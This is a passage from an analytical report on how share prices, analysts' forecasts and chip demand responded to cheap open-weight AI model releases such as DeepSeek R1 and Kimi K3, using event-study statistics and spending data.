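| 35 per cent | 49 points |
| 50 per cent | 34 points |
| 75 per cent | 23 points |
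| 100 per cent | 17 points |

The same price fall can therefore mean that investors became nearly certain of a mild setback or that they saw a moderately higher risk of ruin. If the bad outcome would reduce the company's value by less than 17 per cent, no change in the probability of that outcome could explain the whole fall.

A rise in r reduces the implied change in belief further. With Damodaran's figures, a rise from 9 to 9.5 per cent lowers Nvidia's value by about 9 per cent. The change in belief then has to account for a fall of a little under 9 per cent. If the bad future halves the company's value, the probability of that future rises by 17 points instead of 34. If r rises to 10 per cent, the implied change in belief almost disappears.

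In standard finance theory, uncertainty about a single company doesn't raise the discount rate, r, because investors can spread their money across many companies. Only risks that affect the whole market do. A threat to AI spending might be such a risk, since AI companies make up a large part of the American market. But Apple's shares rose on the day Nvidia's fell, which suggests that investors were mainly revising their profit forecasts for particular companies.

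The calculation also measures only the part of the news that investors had not expected. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* that results of this kind depend on the dates chosen and on how likely people thought the event was beforehand. If investors had thought there was an even chance that a model like R1 would arrive, a 17 per cent fall on its arrival would mean that such a model makes Nvidia worth about 29 per cent less than it would be without one. Investors had some warning, because DeepSeek had released V3 a month earlier. Snowberg and colleagues suggest measuring the earlier probability from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

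### Who keeps the profit

A fall in one company's value may also mean that investors expect its profits to go to someone else. Axios interpreted the January 2025 fall as a change in investors' view of which companies would earn the profits from AI. Taboga argues more generally that open-weight models redistribute profits among the companies that make chips, run data centres, train models and sell finished services, but don't eliminate them.

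His main reason is that customers buy a service, and the model is only one part of it. A company that downloads K3's weights still needs chips to run the model, software that connects it to tools and current information, and staff to keep it working. Even Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of launching K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

Customers also have reasons to stay with their existing supplier, since they have built their working routines around it and their chat history is hard to move. Banks, hospitals and public bodies also need a supplier that will accept legal responsibility for the service and explain how it handles their data. Taboga thinks this is a particular obstacle for Chinese developers because Chinese law can require them to cooperate with state intelligence.

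Customers' willingness to pay more for closed models gives this argument some support. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter in mid-2025 in which closed models processed about 80 per cent of tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, although open models achieved about 90 per cent of their performance for $0.23. Demirer and colleagues also found that open models cost 87 per cent less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, but had only a quarter of the use in December 2025. They suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that customers may worry about privacy, reputation and support. Which explanation is right matters for a valuation, because a rival can overcome a lead in ability with one good release but needs years to build a reputation.

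The same marketplace also shows how quickly customers can leave a supplier. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February. Google, Anthropic and xAI each led in usage at some point during the year. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so companies that have built a supplier's tools into their own systems probably move more slowly. But the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars, according to Taboga.

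A developer's lead is also worth less if rivals can copy its model through distillation. Taboga thinks this works poorly for long tasks. If at each step the copy has a probability x of departing from what the original would do, the probability of at least one departure in T steps is 1 − (1 − x)ᵀ. When x is 1 per cent, that is 63 per cent over 100 steps. The copy also has not learned how the original recovers from mistakes. Developers hide much of their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful material to train on. Taboga still considers the question open, because a copy can do well on benchmarks without being able to recover from mistakes, and investors pay attention to benchmarks.

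### The open-source precedent

Taboga draws a historical comparison with open-source software, which anyone can use and modify without paying for a licence. When it spread in the 1990s, established software companies feared that it would wipe out their profits. Three decades later, both open-source and proprietary software are profitable. Open-source programs suited organisations with their own engineers, while many others preferred to pay for a finished system with support. Free software for running websites also helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for paid databases and cloud computing.

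Some of the threatened companies eventually made money from the free programs. Microsoft opposed Linux, an open-source operating system, but later offered it on its own cloud. Oracle, which sold databases, bought the developer of MySQL, a popular free alternative. Taboga concludes that a company gains when the products used alongside its own become cheaper, provided that it controls something customers can't easily get elsewhere. On this view, a cloud company could welcome a good open-weight model even if the model hurts developers whose products the company sells.

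Taboga acknowledges two limits to the comparison. First, volunteers wrote much of the early open-source software, whereas companies spend heavily to train open-weight models, publish them for strategic reasons, and could stop publishing them if those reasons changed. Second, the companies whose main product became free lost money, even though the industry as a whole grew.

The comparison also relies on companies that survived, so it may make adaptation look easier than it was. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to run, but every answer from an open-weight model takes chip time that someone has to pay for. This difference favours chipmakers and cloud companies.

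Other writers are less optimistic about model developers. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, expects them to become low-margin suppliers of a commodity and thinks every current trend points that way. Damodaran takes a position in between. He argued soon after R1 that DeepSeek would split AI into a cheap, highly competitive market and a premium one, according to Barchart's *The Dean of Valuation Says Nvidia Stock Could Plunge by 31%*.

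In his August 2026 slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran expects closed models to give their developers more pricing power, and costs to fall more easily for basic products than for premium ones. He also estimates the revenue Anthropic would need to justify a rumoured value of $2 trillion. If the AI market takes ten years to mature, the company would need nearly $1.2 trillion a year, even with an after-tax operating margin of 30 per cent. If competition held the margin to 10 per cent, it would need about three times as much.

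## How share prices reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

In theory, a cheaper model can raise or lower a chipmaker's value, depending on how much more AI people buy. Share prices show which effect investors expected, but they can also move for reasons unrelated to the news. Part of Nvidia's 17 per cent fall on 27 January 2025 might have happened without DeepSeek. Economists use event studies to try to separate that part from the rest.

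### How an event study works

Researchers first choose an event window, the days over which they assume investors reacted. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, recommends including at least the day of the announcement and the day after, because companies often publish news after the stock market closes.

The next step is to estimate what the share would have returned without the news. The most common method, the market model, assumes a steady relationship between the share and the market as a whole:

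R = α + β × M + ε

R is the share's return on a given day, M is the market's return that day, α is the share's average daily drift, β measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and ε is the remainder. The researcher estimates α and β from an earlier period, such as the 120 trading days before the event, excluding the event window so that the event cannot affect the estimate of normal returns.

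The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. Suppose Nvidia's α is zero and its β is 2, so that it usually moves twice as much as the market. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5 per cent on 27 January 2025. Nvidia's expected return that day would then be −3 per cent. Its shares fell 17 per cent, so its abnormal return would be −14 per cent.

If the window covers several days, the researcher adds up the daily abnormal returns to get the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. The last step is to ask how often chance alone would produce a CAR of that size:

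t = CAR / (σ × √L)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns in ordinary times, and L is the number of days in the window. Researchers usually call a result significant if t is above 2 or below −2, because chance alone would produce such a value only about one time in twenty. If Nvidia's σ is 3 per cent, its t for 27 January is −4.7, far below −2.

The same formula explains why researchers prefer short windows. In a 60-day window, an abnormal return of −14 per cent would give a t of only −0.6, because the share could easily drift that far in three months without any special news. *Econometrics of Event Studies* (Kothari and Warner, 2006) says short-window methods are quite reliable but studies that follow shares for a year or more have serious limitations.

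### What goes wrong with a single release

Event studies work best with many events. MacKinlay's example uses 600 earnings announcements from 30 companies. Other news also moved those shares, but it differed from date to date, so most of its effect cancels out in the average. R1's release was a single event, so the effect of any other news on 27 January stays in the estimate. Studying hundreds of companies on that day doesn't solve the problem, because the same news could have affected all of them.

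*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that, on average around 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, the shares that had been most sensitive to AI over the previous 13 weeks did better than the least sensitive ones. This average is of little use for understanding the reaction to R1, because a more capable model and a cheaper one could push the same share in opposite directions. The study also lists R1 twice, on 20 January for its release and on 27 January for what the study calls market recognition. An analysis that used only the release date would have missed the fall in share prices.

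Adjusting for the market is harder when the affected company makes up much of the index. If Nvidia made up 6 per cent of the S&P 500, its fall alone took a percentage point off the index. The rest of the market would then have fallen by only about half a per cent, and measured against that, Nvidia's abnormal return would be nearer to −16 than −14 per cent.

Kothari and Warner also warn that an event can itself make shares more volatile, in which case a σ from calmer months makes the result look too certain. Even if Nvidia's σ had doubled to 6 per cent, t would still have been −2.3, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall. However, the test does not show which piece of news caused it.

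### The two episodes side by side

Taboga compares the January 2025 fall with the one around the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026. He reports plain price changes, with nothing subtracted for the market:

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
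| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |

Each figure is the change from the closing price on the first date to the closing price on the last. The January window runs from a Friday to a Monday, so it covers one day of trading, and the July window covers two.

The two broad indices fell by almost the same amount in both episodes, but different companies lost the most. The January losses fit Taboga's view of R1 as news about the cost of making AI, since cheaper AI might need fewer chips than analysts had assumed. *AI Stocks Tumble on China’s DeepSeek AI Advances* (Gard, 2025), published on the day of the sell-off, also linked it to a reduced need for chips, and added that the news could affect electricity companies, whose shares had benefited from expected demand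 from data centres.

K3 came with no similar claim about efficiency. If it was mainly news of another supplier, as Taboga thinks, the companies with the most to lose were those that sold a similar product and little else. These included Zhipu and MiniMax. Before K3, MiniMax had the only open model that accepted both images and video. Moonshot, K3's developer, was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its yearly revenue.

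This reading is plausible, but the table supports some parts of it better than others. Zhipu and MiniMax have no January 2025 figures, so we can't tell whether R1 would have hurt their share prices as much as K3 did. Some of the difference between the two episodes may reflect which companies had a share price at the time.

The small share price changes at China's large technology companies are also hard to interpret. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi all publish good open-weight models, yet in July Alibaba and Tencent barely fell and Xiaomi rose 3.9 per cent. Taboga argues that their other businesses, such as cloud computing and devices, help them make money from AI even when models become cheap. But those businesses also make an AI laboratory's losses harder to see in the company's share price. If the laboratory makes up 5 per cent of the company's value and loses 35 per cent of its own value,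 the company's shares fall by less than 2 per cent. It is therefore unclear from share prices whether Alibaba's laboratory was better protected than Zhipu or is only a small part of Alibaba.

The 5.8 per cent fall in the chip index is the hardest of July's share price moves to explain simply, because an extra supplier charging near-frontier prices gives investors little reason to expect lower chip sales. Other news could explain the fall. Investors were already marking down chip shares, fighting between the United States and Iran had escalated again, and companies were reporting their results. Even so, one headline that Taboga cites attributed a $3.3 trillion loss in the value of chip shares to K3.

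With the same illustrative β and σ as before, Nvidia's expected return over the July window was −3 per cent and its abnormal return was −1.6 per cent. Over two days, that gives a t of −0.4, which is indistinguishable from chance. Zhipu's fall is much harder to attribute to chance. Even if its shares normally moved by 8 per cent a day, a fall of 35 per cent in two days would give a t of about −3. Under the same assumption, MiniMax's t is only −1.5.

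Taboga's figures do not estimate how much either model moved share prices. He warns that the models' effects could have been larger than the figures, because good news in the same days could have offset part of the losses. For instance, if strong results elsewhere in the industry had lifted Nvidia by 3 per cent on 27 January, DeepSeek's effect would have been about −20 per cent.

Taboga also reports that futures linked to Anthropic fell 1.8 per cent around K3's launch, and those linked to OpenAI fell 5.0 per cent. Neither company was yet listed on a stock exchange. The futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may be thinly traded, so their prices deserve less weight than those of ordinary shares.

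### Did companies that use AI gain?

Chipmakers' shares fell, but cheaper AI should help the companies that buy it. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary working paper from Singapore Management University, estimates how much those companies gained from R1.

Zhao began with 5,847 companies and removed those with missing data. To focus on users of AI, Zhao also excluded developers of AI models and makers of computers and chips, which left 3,474 American companies. Zhao then searched the transcripts of their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts, for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". Zhao classified the 733 companies that had used any of these terms at least once as highly exposed to generative AI.

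A company needs only one passing remark in two years to count as exposed. But Zhao used a language model to classify the remarks, and by that classification about 90 per cent of the exposed companies said they had already adopted the technology.

The event window runs from 21 January, the first trading day after R1's release, to 28 January, when American internet searches for DeepSeek peaked. Zhao estimated expected returns with a three-factor model, which works like the market model but also allows for differences between small and large companies, and between shares that are cheap and expensive relative to the company's accounting value.

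Over those six trading days, shares in exposed companies outperformed the others by 2.3 percentage points. When Zhao compared companies in the same industry and controlled for size, age, debt, profitability and similar traits, the difference fell by about half, to 1.2 points (t = 2.63). The exposed companies were worth $16.7 trillion in total, and 1.2 per cent of that is the study's headline figure of $200.4 billion.

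That total is probably too high. Zhao's regression gives every company equal weight, and the gain was larger among small companies. For companies above the median size, it was only 0.7 per cent and not statistically significant. Companies below the median were each worth less than about $1.5 billion, so the larger ones account for nearly all of the $16.7 trillion. Applying 0.7 per cent to that whole amount gives about $117 billion.

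Both figures are also gains relative to companies that hadn't mentioned generative AI, so the exposed companies' combined value may not have risen by that much. The $200 billion is about a third of the roughly $600 billion that Nvidia lost in one day, though Zhao calls the two comparable.

Zhao suggests that an open-weight model might raise the value of companies that use it because it is cheaper and because they can run it on their own machines without sending confidential data to a supplier. The gain was larger for young companies and those that find it hard to raise money, which fits the cost explanation. It was also larger in competitive industries and among companies that spend heavily on research, which fits the confidentiality explanation.

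Gains differed most between industries. In business and personal services, exposed companies gained about 3.8 per cent relative to unexposed ones, but elsewhere they gained only 0.2 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero. Zhao attributes this difference to the amount of customer data that service companies hold. However, business services also include software makers that build products on AI models. Investors may have expected them to earn more because they could now buy the models more cheaply, which would have little to do with privacy.

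### How far to trust the 1.2 per cent

Zhao ran two placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. The first replaced the AI terms with terms about tariffs, also much discussed that January, and found no difference between companies that had used the tariff terms and those that had not. The second kept the AI terms but covered the six trading days before the release. The exposed companies did 0.6 per cent worse than the others over those days, but the difference was not statistically significant. Companies that had talked only about older kinds of AI did not gain after R1.

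These tests make it less likely that Zhao's result reflects a general advantage of talkative or technical companies. They do not address the more basic problem that similar companies' shares tend to rise and fall together. On a day with good news for software companies, almost any trait that software companies have in common will appear to predict returns.

*Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this misleads researchers. It tested whether American share returns on each day from 1991 to 2021 were related to company traits such as size, debt or cash holdings. A test at the 1 per cent level should give a false positive on one day in a hundred, but the typical trait was significant on more than one day in five. Grouping companies by industry when calculating the margin of error helped only a little. The paper estimates that margins of error in such studies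 need to be two to three times as wide.

Zhao's margins of error do not correct for shares moving together. If they should be two to three times as wide, the t-statistic of 2.63 falls to between 0.9 and 1.3, and the gain is no longer significant. Nearly all of the study's many variations, which use different windows and measures of exposure, also show a significant gain, but even the highest t-statistic among them, 3.75, would fall below 2. The variations that cover the days around the release all use overlapping returns from the same short period, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

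Cohn and colleagues recommend a different test, which here would mean calculating the gap between exposed and unexposed companies for many earlier windows of the same length and checking whether the gap after R1 was unusually large. Zhao's second placebo test covers only one such window, which is too few to show the normal range. But its gap of 0.6 per cent, in a week without R1, suggests that the 1.2 per cent gap after R1 may not be exceptional.

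The exposed companies kept outperforming after the window closed, gaining another 1.1 per cent relative to the others over the next ten trading days and 2.2 per cent over the next twenty. Zhao takes this as evidence that the first gain was not a brief overreaction. But if investors had priced in R1 by 28 January, the exposed companies should have had no further advantage from it. Either investors reacted very slowly, or these companies were doing well that winter for other reasons, which could also explain some of the original 1.2 per cent gain.

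### The suppliers' loss and other checks

Zhao separately studied 217 suppliers of AI: seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, and makers of computers and electronic equipment. Their average cumulative abnormal return was −4.6 per cent. Suppliers that had talked about generative AI before the release lost about 3 percentage points more than those that had not.

If the 217 returns were independent of one another, an average loss of 4.6 per cent would have a t of about −11. But these companies have much in common, and Kolari and Pynnonen (2010), in *Event Study Testing with Cross-Sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns*, show that even a fairly low correlation leads to serious errors when all the companies share an event date. As a rough guide, if the abnormal returns of N companies have an average correlation of ρ, the margin of error should be wider by a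 factor of

√(1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With 217 companies and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 4.8 and t shrinks to about −2.4. With a correlation of 0.2, t is about −1.7, and the loss is no longer significant by the usual standard. The suppliers' loss is still better supported than the users' gain, because it is larger and is consistent with the fall in Taboga's chip index.

Zhao also looked for signs that the exposed companies' prospects had improved. Analysts raised their profit forecasts for these companies by about 7 percentage points more than for others, and press coverage became more favourable. Both results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent. Companies were also reporting earnings in those weeks, which changes forecasts even without a new model.

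Exposed companies were also about 11 percentage points more likely to say on later earnings calls that they had adopted, or planned to adopt, DeepSeek or similar open models. This is weak evidence for the share-price result, because companies that talked about ChatGPT in 2024 would probably talk about DeepSeek in 2025 even if it didn't raise their profits.

Zhao repeated the main test on 4,600 companies listed in China, using their 2023 annual reports to measure exposure. The exposed companies gained 2.1 per cent relative to others in the same industry, with a t-statistic of about 4.6. The correction that Cohn and colleagues suggest for American shares would reduce this to between 1.5 and 2.3, so the Chinese result is more likely to remain significant than the American one. Zhao also asked 925 Chinese companies about DeepSeek, mostly in March 2025, through websites where investors can write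 to management. About 23 per cent said they were already using it, and another 32 per cent said they planned to.

### The week before the fall

R1 came out on Monday 20 January 2025, a holiday for American stock markets. Markets were open for the next four days, but chip shares fell mainly on the following Monday, 27 January. By then much of the important information had been public for at least a week. R1's price was available on the day of release, and DeepSeek had published the training cost of the underlying model on 27 December 2024.

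Zhao's results for suppliers also suggest that the reaction came late. After allowing for other differences, suppliers that had talked about generative AI lost 2.8 percentage points more than other suppliers over the six-day window. The difference was 2.7 points in the last three days alone, from 24 to 28 January, so investors seem to have barely distinguished between the two groups in the first three days.

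One explanation is that investors needed time to judge DeepSeek's claims. DeepSeek had reported its costs and test scores itself, so investors had good reason to doubt them. Outsiders could check the model's quality because its weights were public, but testing it and writing up the results took several days. If this explanation is right, the fall on 27 January reflected investors' considered judgement, despite the delay.

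Another possibility is that most investors hadn't noticed. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, counted posts about DeepSeek on the social network Bluesky and grouped users by interest and profession. AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers posted slightly more about it soon after 20 January. Groups further from the subject posted little about it until 27 January. Bluesky users are not a sample of investors, but the pattern shows that specialists can know about news a week before most other people.

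But public attention cannot be the whole explanation, because much of it came after share prices fell. In nearly all the groups for which Huynh and colleagues had enough data, activity peaked on 28 January, the same day as American internet searches. Nvidia's record loss of market value was itself major news, and many people probably heard of DeepSeek because of it. Zhao's event window ends on the day searches peaked, so investors' reaction helped to determine the window used to measure it.

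News about adoption fits the timing of the share price falls best. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on Sunday 26 January, and American investors could first trade on that news on Monday. But it fits less well with which companies lost the most value. A popular rival to ChatGPT is bad news mainly for OpenAI, but Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, fell only 2.1 per cent. People who switch chatbots still need chips to answer their questions. The ranking could explain Nvidia's loss if investors treated it as proof that R1 was as good as DeepSeek had reported, and therefore that its low costs mattered.

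The explanations also overlap, because people notice models that many others are using and then test them. The 17 per cent fall is better evidence about chip demand if investors had spent a week checking R1's costs than if they had heard of it that morning and sold in a hurry. A later recovery in Nvidia's shares would not show which explanation mattered more, because months of other news would have contributed to it.

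The delay also weakens the statistical test. Any of the five trading days from 21 to 27 January could have been the reaction date, so a researcher who looks at the price chart and then tests the day with the largest fall has in effect run five tests. At the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive in five independent tests is 23 per cent. This is a serious problem for small price changes, though it hardly matters for a fall as large as Nvidia's.

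### Smaller reactions in 2026

The evidence on other releases consists mostly of single price changes in news reports, not adjusted for moves in the wider market. The right date to measure from is even harder to choose for TurboQuant, Google's memory-saving method, than for R1, because the paper came out long before the blog post. If Micron's shares normally moved by 3 per cent a day, their fall of 4.8 per cent on 26 March 2026 would give a t-statistic of −1.6, which could be due to chance.

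Comparing Micron with Sandisk, which makes flash storage, is a little more informative because it removes whatever affected all memory makers equally. Sandisk fell 3.6 percentage points more than Micron that day. This is consistent with a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst's expectation of lasting harm to flash storage, but it would also happen if Sandisk's shares were more volatile.

Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 42 per cent on 22 June 2026. That is too large to be an ordinary daily movement, but its cause is less certain. The company had published GLM-5.2's weights six days earlier, and JPMorgan's higher forecasts may have moved the shares as much as the model did. The 42 per cent rise was also measured at the morning's peak, so it isn't comparable with Taboga's returns, which use closing prices.

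Nvidia's record close on the day of DeepSeek's V4 preview also has several possible explanations. Investors may have come to expect cheap Chinese models, or to believe that cheaper AI would sell more chips. Other good news may also have outweighed any harm from V4. If V4 had taken 2 per cent off Nvidia's value while other news added 3 per cent, the shares would still have risen, and with a σ of 3 per cent an event study could not have detected the loss.

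## What analysts changed, and what happened to demand and prices afterwards

Analysts at banks and research firms explain their estimates, so a revision can show which assumption a cheaper model changed. Those who cover Nvidia can work forward from its customers' budgets:

1. Forecast capital expenditure, the money that cloud companies and AI developers will spend on lasting assets such as data centres.
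2. Estimate how much of it will go on Nvidia's products, which gives Nvidia's revenue.
3. Subtract costs and tax, and divide the profit by the number of shares, which gives earnings per share.
4. Multiply by the number of dollars investors will pay for each dollar of yearly earnings, which analysts call the multiple.

If customers spend $500 billion, 40 per cent of it goes to Nvidia, and Nvidia keeps 55 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, its profit is $110 billion, or $4.47 for each of its 24.6 billion shares. At 32 times earnings, the price target is $143.

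A cheaper model could affect any of these steps. If customers need fewer chips and cut their spending by a tenth, the target also falls by a tenth, to $129. If the model runs well on a rival's chips, Nvidia gets a smaller share of the spending. Nvidia might also have to lower its prices, and would then keep less of each dollar of sales as profit. Or the analyst can keep these forecasts and lower the multiple, which stands in for everything after the last forecast year. Lowering it from 32 to 29 has almost the same effect as the cut in spending, but the analyst doesn't have to estimate how many fewer chips customers will buy.

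### January 2025: one lower multiple

On 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, Morgan Stanley cut its price target for them from $166 to $152. According to *Morgan Stanley cuts Nvidia stock target after DeepSeek release* (2025), the bank's analysts lowered the earnings multiple from 35 to 32. Both targets imply earnings of about $4.75 a share, so the analysts appear to have left their earnings forecast unchanged. Industry contacts had told them that DeepSeek would not change spending plans. The analysts also mentioned export controls and customers waiting for Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, so R1 may not explain the whole cut.

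A lower multiple is weak evidence about chip demand. It mostly reflects investors' increased caution, which was already clear from the fall in the share price.

Other firms left their estimates unchanged. In *Nvidia*, Colello (2025) kept the research firm Morningstar's estimate of the value of an Nvidia share at $130. He doubted that cloud companies and AI developers would pause their plans, because he believed demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. He also had less reason than most to revise his estimate, since it was already below the market price before the fall. *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* (Athrappully, 2025) gives closing prices of $142.62 on Friday 24 January and $118.51 on Monday 27 January.

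Citi kept its price target for Nvidia at $175, Quartz reported, and Cantor Fitzgerald repeated its target of $200, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Price Target Cut to $152.00 by Analysts at Morgan Stanley*. Both did so on the day of the fall, with little time to rework their forecasts. Few dated revisions from those weeks are public. Zhao's finding that analysts raised their profit forecasts concerns companies that use AI, so it doesn't show how forecasts for chipmakers changed.

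Analysts' opinions are much easier to find than their revised numbers, and most of those opinions were calm. Kunjan Sobhani, who covers Nvidia for Bloomberg Intelligence, called fears for chip demand "premature" and thought cheap AI might open a new market that could benefit Nvidia, according to Opening Bell Daily's *DeepSeek just handed Nvidia a $589 billion one-day loss*. *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) quotes analysts at several other firms. Mizuho and Raymond James expected lower costs to bring in more customers, and Raymond James added that cloud companies might earn back their investment sooner. Oppenheimer expected those companies to adopt DeepSeek's techniques themselves. Tristan Gerra of Baird doubted the saving because DeepSeek had built on existing research.

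Gerra's defence of Nvidia is hard to reconcile with Mizuho's, because a saving that was mostly an illusion could not attract many new customers. None of the notes Confino quotes includes an estimate of how much demand would grow, although the argument for buying Nvidia's shares depended on that number.

Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson took the opposite view. He told Morrow (2025) in *DeepSeek just blew up the AI industry's narrative* that expanding data centres at the current pace was "highly unlikely to be economic to Nvidia's customers". He still thought developing better algorithms was worthwhile, but that energy-hungry projects on the scale of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan announced a week earlier, were wasteful.

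### June 2026: a different worry

Some analysts were more alarmed by GLM-5.2 than their firms had been by R1. In January 2025 Jefferies had called the market's reaction to R1 largely overdone. In June 2026 its strategist Christopher Wood described GLM-5.2 as another DeepSeek moment, according to *美股AI股再遇「DeepSeek時刻」*, a report from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. People in the industry had told him the model nearly matched Anthropic's best at about a quarter of the cost per token. Jefferies thought companies might move some of their AI work from the cloud to their own servers.

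Morgan Stanley's trading desk saw companies moving work to cheaper models of similar quality. It did not think demand for AI was weakening, but warned that investors might have to reconsider the growth they expected from Nvidia's supply chain, cloud platforms and data centres. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro nearly matched Claude Fable 5 on about 90 per cent of everyday work at about 1.5 per cent of the cost.

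These cost ratios are rough. GLM-5.2's list price for output tokens was 9 per cent of Fable 5's and 18 per cent of Opus 4.8's, so Wood's figure of a quarter looks cautious. V4's larger version launched at about 7 per cent of Fable 5's output price, so Reid must have used a different measure or a later price.

In January 2025, the analysts worried mainly about how many chips Nvidia would sell. In June 2026, they also worried about how much OpenAI and Anthropic could charge, and therefore what the two companies would be worth when they went public.

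鉅亨網 reports no new price target or profit forecast from any of the three firms. JPMorgan's new forecasts that month were for Zhipu, not an American company. The falls in American technology shares that week can't be used in place of these figures, because the immediate trigger was a report that OpenAI might delay its stock-market listing.

### Customers kept spending

Nvidia's largest customers announced their 2025 budgets within two weeks of the January sell-off. Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion, while analysts had expected about $60 billion (Advisor Perspectives, *DeepSeek Fails to Deter $325 Billion Gamble of the Century*, 2025). Amazon planned to spend about $105 billion, compared with an expected $86 billion (Shibu, 2025). Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion in its financial year and Meta up to $65 billion, for a total of about $325 billion across the four companies.

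Alphabet's and Amazon's spending plans together exceeded expectations by $34 billion. With the illustrative figures above, that would add nearly $10 to Nvidia's price target, reversing most of Morgan Stanley's recent $14 cut. The real effect would be smaller, because part of Amazon's budget goes to its other businesses. On 7 February the Swiss bank UBS raised its forecast of the companies' spending in *Raising our big tech capex forecast* (2025).

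These budgets show that R1 did not make companies cut spending quickly, but they provide little evidence about its longer-run effect. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had announced its plan in the week before the sell-off. Large companies also order chips and start buildings long before the spending appears in their accounts, so they could hardly have changed their plans in a fortnight. Spending had already risen 63 per cent in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025).

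Budgets for 2026 are better evidence, because the companies had had a year to respond by then. In January 2026 analysts expected the four companies to spend about $475 billion that year. On 6 February, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) put the companies' own forecasts at about $650 billion, which was 37 per cent above the analysts' estimate and twice the plans for 2025. The analysts' error in estimating spending, the first step in their models, was therefore much larger than the 8 per cent that Morgan Stanley cut from its target after R1.

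### Token use and chip sales

Use of AI models grew even faster than spending. Taboga estimates weekly traffic on OpenRouter and separates out the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four US companies, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
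| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total traffic on OpenRouter rose 109-fold in 18 months. The four American companies lost most of their share in the last six of those months, but developers still used their closed models 39 times as much as in January 2025. But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its traffic also rises when developers switch to it from buying directly from a supplier.

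Nvidia's revenue covers far more of the industry. It was $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and $82 billion a year later. In November 2026 the company reported $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, including $107.6 billion from data centres, and forecast $130 billion for the next (Mint, 2026). The November figure may be less reliable, because on 4 December the company admitted to problems in its financial controls and said it would have to delay a public filing about its finances (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*).

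Revenue understates the growth in computing power. Chips work for years, so the total in use would have kept growing even if Nvidia's sales had stayed at $44 billion a quarter.

As demand grew, Luria upgraded Nvidia from Neutral to Buy on 11 September 2025 and raised his price target from $195 to $210. He wrote that growth in demand for computing power was "the only thing that matters", according to *Nvidia lifted to Buy at D.A. Davidson amid 'overwhelming growth'* (2025). But his warning in January had been about whether the data centres would be profitable for Nvidia's customers. Nvidia's sales could not show whether they would be, because customers who lose money on the chips can keep buying them for as long as shareholders and lenders cover the losses.

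### Did cheaper AI cause the growth?

Taboga calls this growth the Jevons paradox in practice. The growth could reflect a rebound larger than the original saving, or a smaller rebound combined with other causes. As with Bain's token figures, nobody knows how much use would have grown if prices had stayed the same.

Whether efficiency gains raised or lowered total use of computing power depends on how much of the growth in traffic was caused by lower prices. Epoch AI estimates that prices fell 13-fold a year, which would mean a fall of roughly 47-fold over the 18 months covered by the OpenRouter figures. If lower prices caused the whole 109-fold rise in traffic, the price elasticity of demand was about 1.2, and efficiency gains increased the computing power used. But if traffic would have grown more than 2.3-fold at constant prices, the elasticity was below 1, and efficiency gains reduced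 the computing power used.

Growth of 2.3-fold in 18 months is modest for such a new product. Models also became able to do work that they could not do before at any price. Taboga himself notes that reasoning models and agents use more tokens per task, which raises traffic even if customers bring no additional tasks. Price looks even less important if prices fell only 1.7-fold a year, as in Zhu's index. Explaining all the growth by lower prices would then require an elasticity of almost 6, about five times the highest estimate from cloud computing.

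Nvidia's sales are also hard to interpret, because the company may have had more orders than it could fill. If customers wanted 130 chips for every 100 that Nvidia could make, R1 could have cut demand by a fifth, to 104, without reducing Nvidia's sales. The backlog would have shrunk, but revenue would still have grown as fast as production allowed.

Nvidia's sales since R1 are strong evidence against the prediction that they would soon fall, but much weaker evidence that R1, or cheaper AI in general, made them rise.

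### When sales and share prices part

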